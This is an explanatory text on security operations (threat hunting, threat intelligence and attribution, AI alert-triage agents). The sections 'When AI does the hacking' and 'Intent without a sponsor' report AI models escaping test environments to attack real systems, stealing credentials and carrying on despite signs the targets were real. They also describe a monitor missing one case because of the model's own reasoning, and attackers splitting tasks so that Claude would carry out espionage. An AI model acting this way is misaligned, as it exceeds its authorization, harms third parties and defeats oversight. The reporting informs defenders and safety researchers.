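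But a component with little authority has to rely on its reports to get anything done, so it makes sense to design them as carefully as its permissions. Here, it might have been enough for the analyst to add one line to the ticket saying what would make the login suspicious: "Not harmless if the manager was home by Friday night."

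## How threat hunters search for attackers no alert has reported

After the provider's exclusion, the intruder's later logins from Lisbon will raise no alert, and neither company has an open ticket that leads to WH-07. Someone could still find the intruder through threat hunting, which is searching without an alert. Betaalvereniging's *TaHiTI* (2026), the short version of a method that Dutch banks wrote in 2018, defines it as a search for signs of current or past malicious activity that has evaded existing defenses. The hunter usually starts from a hypothesis about what an intruder would be doing.

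### One hunt from hypothesis to handover

Suppose that in November one of the manufacturer's analysts gets three days to hunt. She has read an intelligence report about criminals who sell factory employees' passwords, so her hypothesis is that someone is logging in from abroad with a stolen one. If so, some accounts should log in from abroad on days when their owners are at work. The company's door badges record who is at work, so she compares the two sets of records:

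```sql
SELECT l.account, l.country, l.time, b.time
FROM logins AS l
JOIN badges AS b
  ON b.account = l.account
 AND DATE(b.time) = DATE(l.time)
WHERE l.abroad = 1
  AND l.time >= DATE('now', '-90 days')
ORDER BY l.time;
```

The query lists each foreign login in the past 90 days to an account whose owner also opened a door at the factory that day. It finds 17. Eleven are by people who came to work before an afternoon flight, and four are by a designer whose phone company routes traffic through another country. The other two came from Lisbon, on the purchasing manager's account, while the manager was in the office.

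Both times, the account connected only to WH-07, for a few minutes. The Lisbon logins stopped on October 22, although nobody had changed the password. This surprises the analyst, who had expected an intruder with a working password to keep using it.

So she revises her hypothesis to say that the intruder may have installed another way into WH-07 and no longer need the password. If so, she would expect the server to be contacting an outside address, even though it only needs to communicate with scanners, printers and the backup system. She runs a second query on its outgoing connections and finds one at 3:00 every night since October 22, to a hosting company the manufacturer doesn't use.

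The analyst has a day left, but she stops because the evidence is strong enough to declare an incident and the next steps involve changing things on a server. She gives the incident commander both queries and says it is still unknown whether the intruder has taken other passwords.

Knowing when to stop is harder if a search finds nothing. Suppose she had put the chance of such an intruder at 5%, and the badge query would expose one 60% of the time. An empty result would lower the chance to about 2% (0.05 × 0.4, divided by 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95). Another query would lower it much further only if it could catch intruders that the first one misses. For example, searching more months of badge records would not expose an intruder who logs in only at weekends as someone who works Monday to Friday, because those logins never conflict with the records. No search brings the chance to zero, so at some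 point she has to judge that another hypothesis is a better use of her time.

### What the published methods leave to the hunter

TaHiTI turns much of the work around a hunt into a six-step procedure. Hunters receive a trigger, such as an intelligence report or an ATT&CK technique, and put a short outline of the hunt on a backlog. They define the hypothesis and the data it needs, carry out the search, document the results, and hand them over to other teams. They classify the hypothesis as proven, disproven or inconclusive. "Disproven" is too strong for a search that found nothing, as the arithmetic above shows, but TaHiTI does have hunters refine and repeat an inconclusive hunt.

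PEAK, a method from the SIEM vendor Splunk, covers more kinds of hunt. Bianco, in *Hypothesis-Driven Hunting with the PEAK Framework*, lists two besides the hypothesis-driven kind. In a baseline hunt, the hunter works out what is normal and looks for deviations, and in a model-assisted hunt, machine learning helps to find them. For hypotheses, Splunk recommends filling in a table called ABLE. The analyst's would look like this:

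| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal who bought an employee's password |
| Behavior | Logs in from abroad as that employee |
| Location | The remote login system |
| Evidence | Login records and door badge records |

The table would have kept her from searching unrelated logs, but neither method could have produced the best idea in the hunt, which was to use the door badges. Neither method includes a formula for when to give up, though Splunk says experience helps with that decision.

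Many hunters have worked without any such method. Betaalvereniging cites a 2017 survey in which only 4.6% of companies that hunted had adopted a published external method. Maxam and Davis (2024), in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes*, interviewed 11 hunters associated with the US Department of Homeland Security and report that most hunting teams have no defined process. The two most common difficulties were assessing how good a hunter is and building and maintaining automation. Assessment is hard because a hunter who finds nothing for a year may be bad at the job or may work for an organization that nobody has broken into.

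*Fuzzy to Clear* (2024), an observational study of full-time hunters, describes a hunting session as gradually building a mental model. This fits the worked example, where the first query was useful because it changed the hunter's idea of what the intruder was doing.

### A second phone at FireEye

The discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion began with an alert and only later became a hunt. In late 2020, the security company FireEye received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told two congressional committees that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. The staff followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone, which meant somebody else was in the network.

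More than 100 employees then worked almost around the clock for weeks. The intruders had left few traces. According to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*, Mandia told the Senate that they had been in the network for months but might be active for three hours one day and then not again for a week. FireEye found that the intruders had stolen tools it used to test customers' defenses, and disclosed the theft on December 8.

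FireEye still did not know how the attackers had got in. After investigators exhausted almost every other lead, they examined a server that ran Orion, network management software from the company SolarWinds. They decided to decompile the entire product, turning the finished program back into code a person can read. A Mandiant executive said in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) that they looked through 50,000 lines of code. They found a backdoor that had arrived in Orion's own software updates. FireEye told SolarWinds on December 12 and the next day published ways to detect the backdoor.

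The first clue came from a rule written beforehand, and asking one employee confirmed that it was real. Almost everything after that depended on people who kept asking how the intruders had got in and were willing to suspect a trusted supplier. In 2023, 3CX and its customers had a more direct clue but took a week to suspect the update.

FireEye also had skills that few companies have, and even skilled investigators had missed this backdoor. Earlier in 2020, the security firm Volexity suspected a SolarWinds server at an American think tank, searched it without finding a backdoor, and disconnected it. Volexity had removed the same intruders before, but they had returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier, as Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever* (2023) recounts.

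### Big Yellow Taxi at the State Department

A rule played a much larger part in finding the attackers who stole Microsoft-hosted email in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how Storm-0558, a Chinese espionage group, obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft's email service accepted the forged tokens. The group read mail at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

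The State Department's SOC noticed odd access to the department's mail on June 15. The next day, a rule its staff called Big Yellow Taxi raised several alerts. The staff had built their rules from three years' experience of suspicious mailbox access. The rules recorded which applications normally opened mailboxes and raised an alert when the pattern changed, so they could catch an intruder whose login looked valid.

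The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and Big Yellow Taxi had produced false positives before. State rated them only moderately serious but investigated, and contacted Microsoft the same day. By June 19, the department had found that the intruder had read six accounts, including those of people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. Recognizing what those people had in common helped the SOC narrow its analysis.

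Curiosity mattered here mainly before the attack, when somebody decided to study MailItemsAccessed, a log that few organizations analyzed. The log also required a premium Microsoft license, which the Commerce Department lacked. Commerce learned of its breach from Microsoft a week later. Microsoft then turned on the log but had not kept the earlier records, so Commerce's staff could not search them, however good their hypotheses were.

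Hunters from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, were working at State on a routine engagement when the alerts came. The Board credits State's rule with the discovery, and the hunters switched to incident response. One case is weak evidence about the value of hunting in general, but it shows that a good rule can detect an intrusion before skilled hunters who are looking elsewhere.

In the investigation that followed, Microsoft first assumed, wrongly, that Storm-0558 had stolen passwords or compromised devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices on Microsoft's early advice, which did not help. After Microsoft realized that the tokens were forged, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including one that involved a quantum computer, but nine months later it still did not know how the group had done it.

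### Free to look, but not to act

By the four tests, a hunter's role is bounded mainly in what the hunter may do. The manufacturer's analyst changed nothing on any machine, so her account could have been read-only. The other limits are weaker. A manager can choose a topic from the backlog, but the hunter writes the hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. The hunter also chooses the evidence, which may include records that nobody collected for security, such as door-badge records. Each hunt ends, but the next one has the same aim, and an organization can never be sure it has no intruders.

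As with the university's read-only AI assistant, a mistaken search wastes only time. But read access still carries risks. Someone who can search all login, badge and mail records can follow every employee's day, and an intruder who took over the hunter's account could see which machines the SOC barely watches.

Reading alone also does not stop an attack. FireEye worked with GoDaddy and Microsoft to trigger a feature that made the SolarWinds backdoor shut itself down, but even this did not remove the intruders from networks they had already entered.

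### Tests of AI hunters

AI agents did poorly at threat hunting in an April 2026 test, although the work seems to suit them because they can write queries quickly and need no power to change anything. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave each of five models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and no guiding questions, and asked it to find the times of malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every ATT&CK tactic. Opus did so for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models did so for none.

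The result is better than it looks. *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* (Williams, 2026) reports on a larger version in which the same model detected an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic. Much of the difference probably comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose an attack leaves 1,000 traces of one tactic and ten of another, and an agent finds 20 and eight. It found under 3% of all the traces, but its average per tactic is 41%. A hunter may need only one real trace to start an investigation, as FireEye did.

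Chona and colleagues used Sigma rules to decide which events in the test were malicious, so a correct answer was an event that a rule could already catch. Real hunters look for what the rules miss, so the scores could overstate or understate the models' ability to hunt. Simbian, the company behind the test, sells AI for security operations and argues that models need additional software of the kind it makes.

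Agents do better when somebody tells them where to start. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), which has 7,542 questions about logged attacks, the best model scored 0.606. A question makes the task easier because the agent can assume there is something to find. *APTInvestBench* (2026) gave agents three unverified leads instead. Eleven models found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions visible in the logs, but cited it for 25.0%. Someone else would have to search again for the uncited evidence before acting on it.

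The agents that Amouyal and colleagues tested found most of the traces, even though the simulation included harmless events meant to resemble attacks. These agents mostly used a newer model than the agents in the April test did. The two tests differ too much to show how much of the better result is due to the newer model, and even newer models are now available. The April scores are therefore poor evidence of what AI hunters can do at the end of 2026.

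Other systems do only part of a hunt. *Evidence-Grounded Retrieval for Investigation Hunt Lead Generation from CTI Reports* (2026) presents AHLERT, which turns intelligence reports into hypotheses and discards those that would need logs the organization doesn't have. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that continuously reviews existing incidents, looks for evidence for and against its own hypotheses, and raises new alerts about activity that earlier detectors missed. Because the agent starts from incidents, nothing would have led it to examine WH-07.

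### When a hunt becomes a rule

Someone who wants a defense made of bounded components can reply that hunting is only a temporary need, because each successful hunt teaches the SOC something that an engineer can turn into a detection rule for software to run. Both methods encourage this. Betaalvereniging suggests counting new and improved detection rules as a measure of a hunting team's value, and the series that begins with Splunk's *Introducing the PEAK Threat Hunting Framework* includes an article on turning hunts into detections.

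The two discoveries partly support the reply. FireEye released more than 500 countermeasures against its stolen tools, which other organizations could use without repeating the investigation. Microsoft gained an almost perfect detection rule. After it revoked the stolen key, none of its own systems signed anything with it, so any new token signed with that key had to come from the intruder.

But these rules were precise because they described one set of tools and one key. A signature for the SolarWinds backdoor could not have caught the malicious 3CX update two years later, although a hunter who remembered SolarWinds might have suspected it. Big Yellow Taxi was broader and could catch a method its creators had never seen, but it raised false alarms, so someone had to judge its alerts. Whether hunting shrinks over time therefore depends on whether defenders write good rules faster than intruders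 find new methods, and none of these sources measures that.

The manufacturer's analyst can have the SIEM run her badge query every day. It would raise about one harmless alert a week, which the company can handle, and would catch the next intruder who uses a stolen password during working hours. She can then spend her next three days on weekend logins.

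## How threat intelligence and attribution reason about attacker intent

The analyst's hunt showed that someone had access to WH-07 but did not reveal what the intruder wanted. The incident commander wants to know because it affects whether to remove the intruder at once or watch them for a while. Threat intelligence, which is evidence-based knowledge about attackers, their methods and their aims, is supposed to help with such questions.

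Some threat intelligence involves little judgment. A list of hostile addresses goes straight into the SIEM, which raises an alert when a machine contacts one of them. A description of how a group works takes more effort to use, because an engineer has to turn it into detection rules. Judgments about what a group is after rarely become rules. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a team lead at a bank whose SOC wanted addresses and techniques, while the risk department wanted to know whether criminals had "the capability and intent to disrupt our business".

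### Why lists of addresses go out of date

Analysts call an address, a file or any other trace that points to an attack an indicator. Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013) ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders block them:

| Indicator | What the attacker has to do next |
|---|---|
| File hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) | Change one bit of the file |
| IP address | Switch to another machine or a proxy service |
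| Domain name | Register a new one, and perhaps wait a day or two until it works everywhere |
| Trace on a network or computer, such as a misspelled browser name | Work out what gave the tool away, and fix it |
| Tool | Find or write another, and learn to use it |
| Technique | Learn a new way of working |

The ranking doesn't account for false alarms, which are rare for hashes and common for techniques. IP addresses are also weak evidence of who is attacking, because attackers often work through chains of compromised machines, as the SANS Internet Storm Center noted in 2013. The Lisbon address may belong to a hacked router whose owner had no part in the attack.

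Bianco wrote the post after the security firm Mandiant published a report in February 2013 linking an espionage group, APT1, to a unit of the Chinese army. Defenders eagerly discussed the report's long list of domain names. They paid much less attention to an appendix on the traces left by more than 40 of the group's tools, although the tools would have been harder to replace than the domains. FireEye (2014), which had bought Mandiant, reported in slides that suspected Chinese groups returned to their normal level of activity with the same targets and techniques, having changed only what Mandiant's report disclosed.

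### How little two expensive sources had in common

Leading vendors of threat intelligence charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year when Bouwman and colleagues studied them. One of the researchers, while interning at an organization that subscribed to two of these vendors, compared their indicators from 2013 to 2018. For the 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4.0% of a group's indicators appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other.

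Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, gives a rough estimate of how many indicators both vendors missed. In one five-month sample, 44 indicators appeared in both feeds, making up 13% of the smaller feed and 1.3% of the larger. The feeds therefore contained about 340 and 3,400 indicators. If each vendor had found its indicators independently, there would be about 340 × 3,400 / 44, or 26,000, in total, and the two feeds together would cover only 14% of them. The true total could be quite different. For example, if the vendors had customers in different countries, their feeds would overlap less than chance predicts, and the method would overestimate the total.

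Apart from poor coverage, the low overlap may result from differences in how vendors define each group. The researchers used a public list to match the vendors' names for each group, but each vendor decides for itself which intrusions belong to that group. Two vendors may therefore agree that a group exists but disagree about much of what it did.

The 14 customers the researchers interviewed worried surprisingly little about missed attacks. They liked small, carefully chosen feeds because these wasted less of their analysts' time.

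### Describing an intrusion with the Diamond Model

Indicators are more useful when an analyst records how they relate. Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013), in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, treat each step of an intrusion as an event with four features, drawn as the corners of a diamond. An adversary uses a capability, over some infrastructure, against a victim. For WH-07, the manufacturer could fill them in like this:

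- **Victim:** the server, and the company that owns it.
- **Infrastructure:** the Lisbon address, and the hosting company that the server contacts at 3:00 each night.
- **Capability:** the purchasing manager's password, and whatever program makes the nightly connection.
- **Adversary:** unknown, as it usually is at first.

Analysts also give each entry a level of confidence and must mark guesses as guesses. They then use one corner to learn about another, which they call pivoting. The program on WH-07 leads to the hosting company's address, and firewall logs show whether other machines in the factory have contacted it too. As in enrichment, one mistake can make the later steps wrong. If hundreds of websites share the address, some of the machines that contacted it may have nothing to do with the intruder.

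The model also links the adversary to the victim, because the victim has something the adversary needs. Caltagirone and colleagues distinguish victims of opportunity, whose loss an attacker would hardly notice, from victims of interest, to whom the attacker will spend money to regain access. The manufacturer's provider saw password attempts from the Lisbon address at two other customers. If those customers are a dentist and a law firm, the intruder is probably trying any password that might work. If all three companies supply the same shipyard, the intruder may be after the shipyard.

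Even when analysts correctly identify the attacker, they may not know the purpose of the attack, because the attacker may be working for someone else. Caltagirone and colleagues call the person who carries out the attack the operator and whoever they work for the customer. One customer can send several operators, with different tools, against the same victim.

### Testing explanations against each other

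People who have thought of one explanation tend to look for evidence that fits it. Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA analyst, proposed a remedy called analysis of competing hypotheses, which Caltagirone and colleagues recommend for analyzing intrusions. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it.

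Suppose technicians quietly copy WH-07's disk and find which files the intruder opened. The commander considers whether the intruder is a spy, a saboteur who wants to be able to stop production, or a gang preparing ransomware.

| Evidence | Spying | Sabotage | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a stolen password | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The server contacts an outside address every night | Fits | Fits | Fits |
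| Each connection sends out only a few hundred bytes | Against | Fits | Fits |
| The intruder read the manual for the packing line's controllers, but no customer or supplier files | Against | Fits | Weakly against |
| A month has passed without any damage | Fits | Fits | Weakly against |

The first two rows are good evidence of an intruder but don't help tell the explanations apart. The next two count against spying, since a spy would normally take documents. The last row is weak evidence because the gang that attacked Ireland's health service waited eight weeks.

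The table leaves out how common each kind of attacker is, so sabotage can be the less likely explanation even though nothing in the table counts against it. Suppose that ransomware gangs are 50 times as likely as saboteurs to break into a company like this, but that a saboteur is five times as likely as a gang to read the controller manual and three times as likely to wait a month. If the two clues are independent, the odds in favor of a gang fall from 50:1 to about 3.3:1 (50 / (5 × 3)), so ransomware is still the better guess.

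Sabotage starts out much more likely for some victims. In February 2024, US agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group found at the utility in Littleton, was preparing to disrupt infrastructure. They argued that its choice of targets and its behavior did not fit traditional espionage.

### Whether to watch or expel the intruder

The commander can remove the intruder today or watch for a week to find any other footholds. Suppose removal today would miss a foothold 40% of the time, a week of watching would cut this to 10%, and a missed foothold would cost $200,000 to deal with later. Watching would then save $60,000 on average.

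Another week of access might cost $10,000 if the intruder is a spy. A saboteur or a ransomware gang might have a 20% chance of striking that week and causing $2 million of damage, an average cost of $400,000. If p is the probability that the intruder is one of these, watching is worthwhile only if:

400,000 × p + 10,000 × (1 − p) < 60,000

This means p has to be below about 13%. The evidence from WH-07 puts it far above that, so the commander should expel the intruder at once. The commander can make this decision without settling whether the intruder is a gang or a saboteur. That distinction matters for the next decision, whether to protect the backups or the packing line first.

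If the evidence had pointed to a spy, the company would also have needed a longer-term plan. In a 2012 conference talk, Aldridge of Mandiant advised victims of such intruders to expect them to return, and to "redefine winning" as making the intruders' job harder and finding them faster.

### Attribution and planted evidence

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the political scientists Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that it is a process of reducing uncertainty rather than a problem that is either solved or not. They divided it into three levels: the technical level covers how the attack happened, the operational level covers what kind of attack it was and what the attacker can do, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. At WH-07, the manufacturer has most of the technical answer and part of the operational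 one, but can only assign probabilities to the rest.

Attackers can also plant evidence. During the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disabled much of the organizers' computer network. Security companies soon found that it resembled the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The best clue seemed to be the malware's Rich header, a hidden record of the Microsoft tools used to build a program. It exactly matched the header of a program from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

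Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed a development tool from 1998, but the code referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when that tool came out. Someone had copied the header from the North Korean program. This finding removed the best evidence against North Korea but didn't show who was responsible.

According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, another researcher, Michael Matonis of FireEye, made progress by pivoting from one piece of evidence to the next. He connected an infected document from the attack to earlier ones aimed at Ukrainian targets, then connected the servers behind those documents to a domain that the FBI had linked to intrusions at US state election boards. In 2020 the US charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Russia also had a motive, since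 the Olympic authorities had banned its team over doping.

The false header was easy to make, but the links between documents and servers had built up over several years and would have been much harder to fake. An analyst should therefore give less weight to evidence that an attacker could easily have planted, even if it matches exactly.

Genuine evidence can also mislead if it fits several explanations. All suspected Chinese groups reacted similarly to the APT1 report, which FireEye's slides treat as confirmation that the state controlled them. But the slides also mention that such groups follow media coverage, so independent groups might have reacted the same way.

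### When AI does the hacking

In September 2025, Anthropic detected people using its AI coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the use of stolen passwords and the choice of which data to keep. In one example, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

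The attackers had divided the work among bounded components. Their system gave separate instances of Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and the attackers claimed to be testing defenses for security firms. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. It could then study the accounts and the instructions given to Claude, which the victims couldn't see. The victims would mostly have found traces of ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic's report doesn't give the evidence for naming China, so readers can't weigh that conclusion against other explanations.

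A victim can reconstruct an attack without being able to identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which an autonomous AI system carried out an entire intrusion into the company's platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face's own AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events and, within hours, reconstructed the timeline and listed the stolen credentials. They could not determine which model the attacker had used, and the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

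The attacker turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had broken out of a test environment. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how the companies found out. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found during an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realized the two incidents were the same. Comparing competing hypotheses would probably not have led Hugging Face to this answer, since the method can only rank explanations that someone has thought of.

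### Intent without a sponsor

Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had also broken into real organizations during tests. In these tests, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret text. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

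There was no hostile sponsor, though an investigator at that company would naturally have looked for a criminal or a government. In a September 2026 assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task. The task was narrow, but none of the instructions specified which systems the models could attack.

The remaining question was whether the model knew its targets were real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had concluded that the model believed it was in a simulation, because the model had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

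Anthropic's researchers ran an experiment that nobody can run on a human intruder. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence in front of it. If it attacked only because it thought the targets were fake, stronger signs that they were real should have stopped it. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized.

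These results suggest that Mythos 5 was reckless and interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. They don't establish what, if anything, it believed, and Anthropic describes the evidence from inside the model as weak. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, though it has given METR, an independent evaluator, access for a separate investigation.

### Language models as judges of intent

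Software that can read reports and logs might do some of this reasoning for defenders. In *Large Language Models are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma tested three models on 350 threat reports. The models were inconsistent and overconfident when extracting facts about campaigns, such as the group responsible, from reports of realistic length. Those models are now old, and a newer one might do much better, though on published cases it might only be repeating the accepted answer from its training data.

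Anthropic's September assessment describes a test of new monitoring software designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness from a model's written reasoning. The company ran the software on the incidents it had studied in depth, and the software caught all of them except the one involving Mythos 5. It missed that one because the model's reasoning led the software to treat the targets as simulated. A human intruder who knows that an AI system will read the logs could leave a persuasive false explanation in them, much as the creators of Olympic Destroyer left a false header.

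### Whether defenders need attribution

Many practitioners think most organizations can ignore attribution. When the APT1 report named a Chinese army unit, Bianco called it "a real breakthrough in the public policy area" but was more excited about the report's technical appendices. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials while the attacker was still unknown. Even a correct attribution may not change much, since the suspected Chinese groups kept the same targets after the APT1 report. Attribution also takes skilled people away from containment, and a wrong attribution could lead them to look for the wrong things.

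This is right about names, at least for a company that can't arrest or sanction anyone, but there are exceptions. Caltagirone and colleagues mention an intruder from the early 1990s, known as Berferd, who resisted technical countermeasures and stopped only after someone phoned the hackers' mothers. Hugging Face also benefited from learning who had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, its chief executive said the company strongly believed there had been no malicious intent, which makes blackmail or a deliberate leak much less likely.

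The skeptical argument is weaker for intent. The commander at the manufacturer could decide to expel the intruder without knowing who they were, but not without estimating whether they meant to do damage. A vendor or government agency can supply part of that estimate, such as how often ransomware gangs attack factories. Someone still has to combine it with what the intruder did on WH-07, including opening the packing line manual and ignoring the customer list.

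## AI triage agents and autonomous investigators

Some SOCs now have an AI agent read every alert before a person does. Suppose the manufacturer buys such a system, and the alert about Word starting PowerShell comes in at 9:41. The next step depends on which of three designs the manufacturer bought.

A classifier receives the alert and any context that other software has gathered, then returns a label and a confidence score, but it can't look anything up itself.

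A fixed chain sends the alert through steps set by an engineer. One agent might examine the laptop and another the clerk's logins, before a third reads their reports and gives a verdict.

A single investigator gets the alert and a set of search tools and decides for itself what to look up. It might start with the web address, move on to the clerk's account and come across the login to the warehouse server.

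In all three designs, somebody else sets the task, and the system has no goal beyond the alert or case. The designs differ mainly in who chooses the evidence. Whether the system may act is a separate decision, and it matters even for a classifier, which can let an intruder through if software closes alerts based on its output.

### What the products do

AgileBlue, a security company with its own analysts, documents a scoring system called Sapphire AI. If Sapphire labels a case benign with a confidence of at least 80, the system closes it after ten minutes. A case goes to an analyst at once if the verdict is malicious, or if new alerts during those ten minutes change the verdict or lower the confidence below 80. Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, offers a similar classifier for single alerts. If the customer turns on automatic closing, it closes only alerts that it labels false positives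 with a confidence above a level the customer sets.

Even a tiny chance of an intrusion can justify escalating a case, so closing a case with a score of 80 would be reckless if that score meant an 80% chance that the case was harmless. A SOC therefore has to check how often cases with a given score turn out to be attacks.

Elastic also runs a fixed chain in its own SOC, and Elastic's description of it is unusually detailed:

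1. Database queries look for known harmless explanations, and the software closes the alert if it finds one. This step uses no AI.
2. For the remaining alerts, more queries collect context from over 20 sources, such as the user's job, their recent login locations and other alerts about the same user or machine from the past 72 hours.
3. A triage agent gives a verdict. If it is "false positive" with high confidence, the software closes the alert.
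4. Otherwise, the software opens a case and calls in specialized agents, for example one for Macs and one for Amazon's cloud. They report what happened, with strict instructions not to judge whether it was malicious.
5. A final agent reads the case and gives the verdict. It can consult Elastic's published research on attackers, but it can't search the logs.

Elastic starts with queries because they use no AI and give the same answer every time, though that answer can be wrong. One query closes certain alerts if the same internet address had a low-risk login in the past 24 hours. An intruder working through the clerk's infected laptop would share the clerk's address and might pass this check. The query has the same weakness as a broad exclusion in a detection rule.

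Other vendors sell a single investigator. D3 Security says in *5 Questions That Expose Whether an "Agentic SOC" Actually Works in Production* that, unlike systems with several agents, its product uses one model for the full investigation, with no handoffs. The company's white paper, *The Agentic SOC Debate*, names Google, Cisco, Dropzone AI, Stellar Cyber and ReliaQuest as promoters of systems with several agents. Riley (2026) reported in June, in *SentinelOne turns Purple AI loose to investigate threats on its own*, that SentinelOne's Purple AI product can now also investigate threats on its own.

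Products also differ in what happens after the investigation. *Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) reports that in November Elastic released a preview of AlertZero, a set of agents that investigate alerts and propose responses with supporting evidence. Elastic's own marketing, in *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC*, describes agents that carry out containment themselves.

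All of this information comes from the products' makers or from trade press coverage of the launches. It describes how the products are supposed to work but is not evidence of how well they work.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

ALERT-BENCH, built by Tsegai and colleagues, is a better source on how such agents fail. It takes activity recorded on a network under attack and replays it through a working SIEM. An agent starts with only one alert. It can look up related alerts, search for a user or an address, count alerts and look for unusual patterns, and must then escalate or close the original alert.

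The main test used 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Tsegai and colleagues tried five common ways of organizing an agent's work, all with the same model, GPT-4.1:

| Method | How the agent works | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Makes up to three lookups, then decides | 40% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five lookups, choosing each one after seeing the last result | 52% |
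| Self-consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54% |
| Self-refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own decision | 51% |
| Chain of verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 70% |

The simplest method did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain of verification used more than six times as much computing and did worst.

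One cause was how the agents treated searches that found nothing. With ReAct, they closed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search had returned any records, but only 30.3% when at least one had. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Closing an alert after empty searches was usually correct anyway, because most alerts are harmless. Across all five methods, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 937 of them were harmless. The other 211 were attacks, about a third of all the attack alerts the agents missed.

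Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors, and chain of verification corrected 25 but spoiled 132. In most of its reversals, self-refine had only reinterpreted existing evidence without retrieving any more. Its reversals were mostly toward escalation, which raised more false alarms, while chain of verification dismissed attacks it had already recognized.

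The agents also put no more effort into closing an alert than into escalating it, and with four of the five methods they had found fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. Closing should take more effort, since a wrong closure does more harm than a wrong escalation.

### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system of their own, AIDA, to avoid these mistakes. It divides the work among four components:

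- The Strategist decides what to look up, and then commits to a proposed decision that cites its evidence.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software with no language model, and it records an empty search separately from a failed one.
- The Adversary sees the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps.
- The Judge decides, or orders another round of searches. To close an alert, it needs positive evidence of a harmless cause or a search thorough enough to justify closing.

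In one case, an alert reported a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account within three minutes and proposed that this was an attack, because no person would log in so often. The Adversary replied that no logins had failed or come from outside the network, and that mail programs often reconnect like this. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents. At that price, the research center NCSA could have investigated its nearly 14,000 remaining alerts a day for about $1,500, instead of with 97 analysts on every shift.

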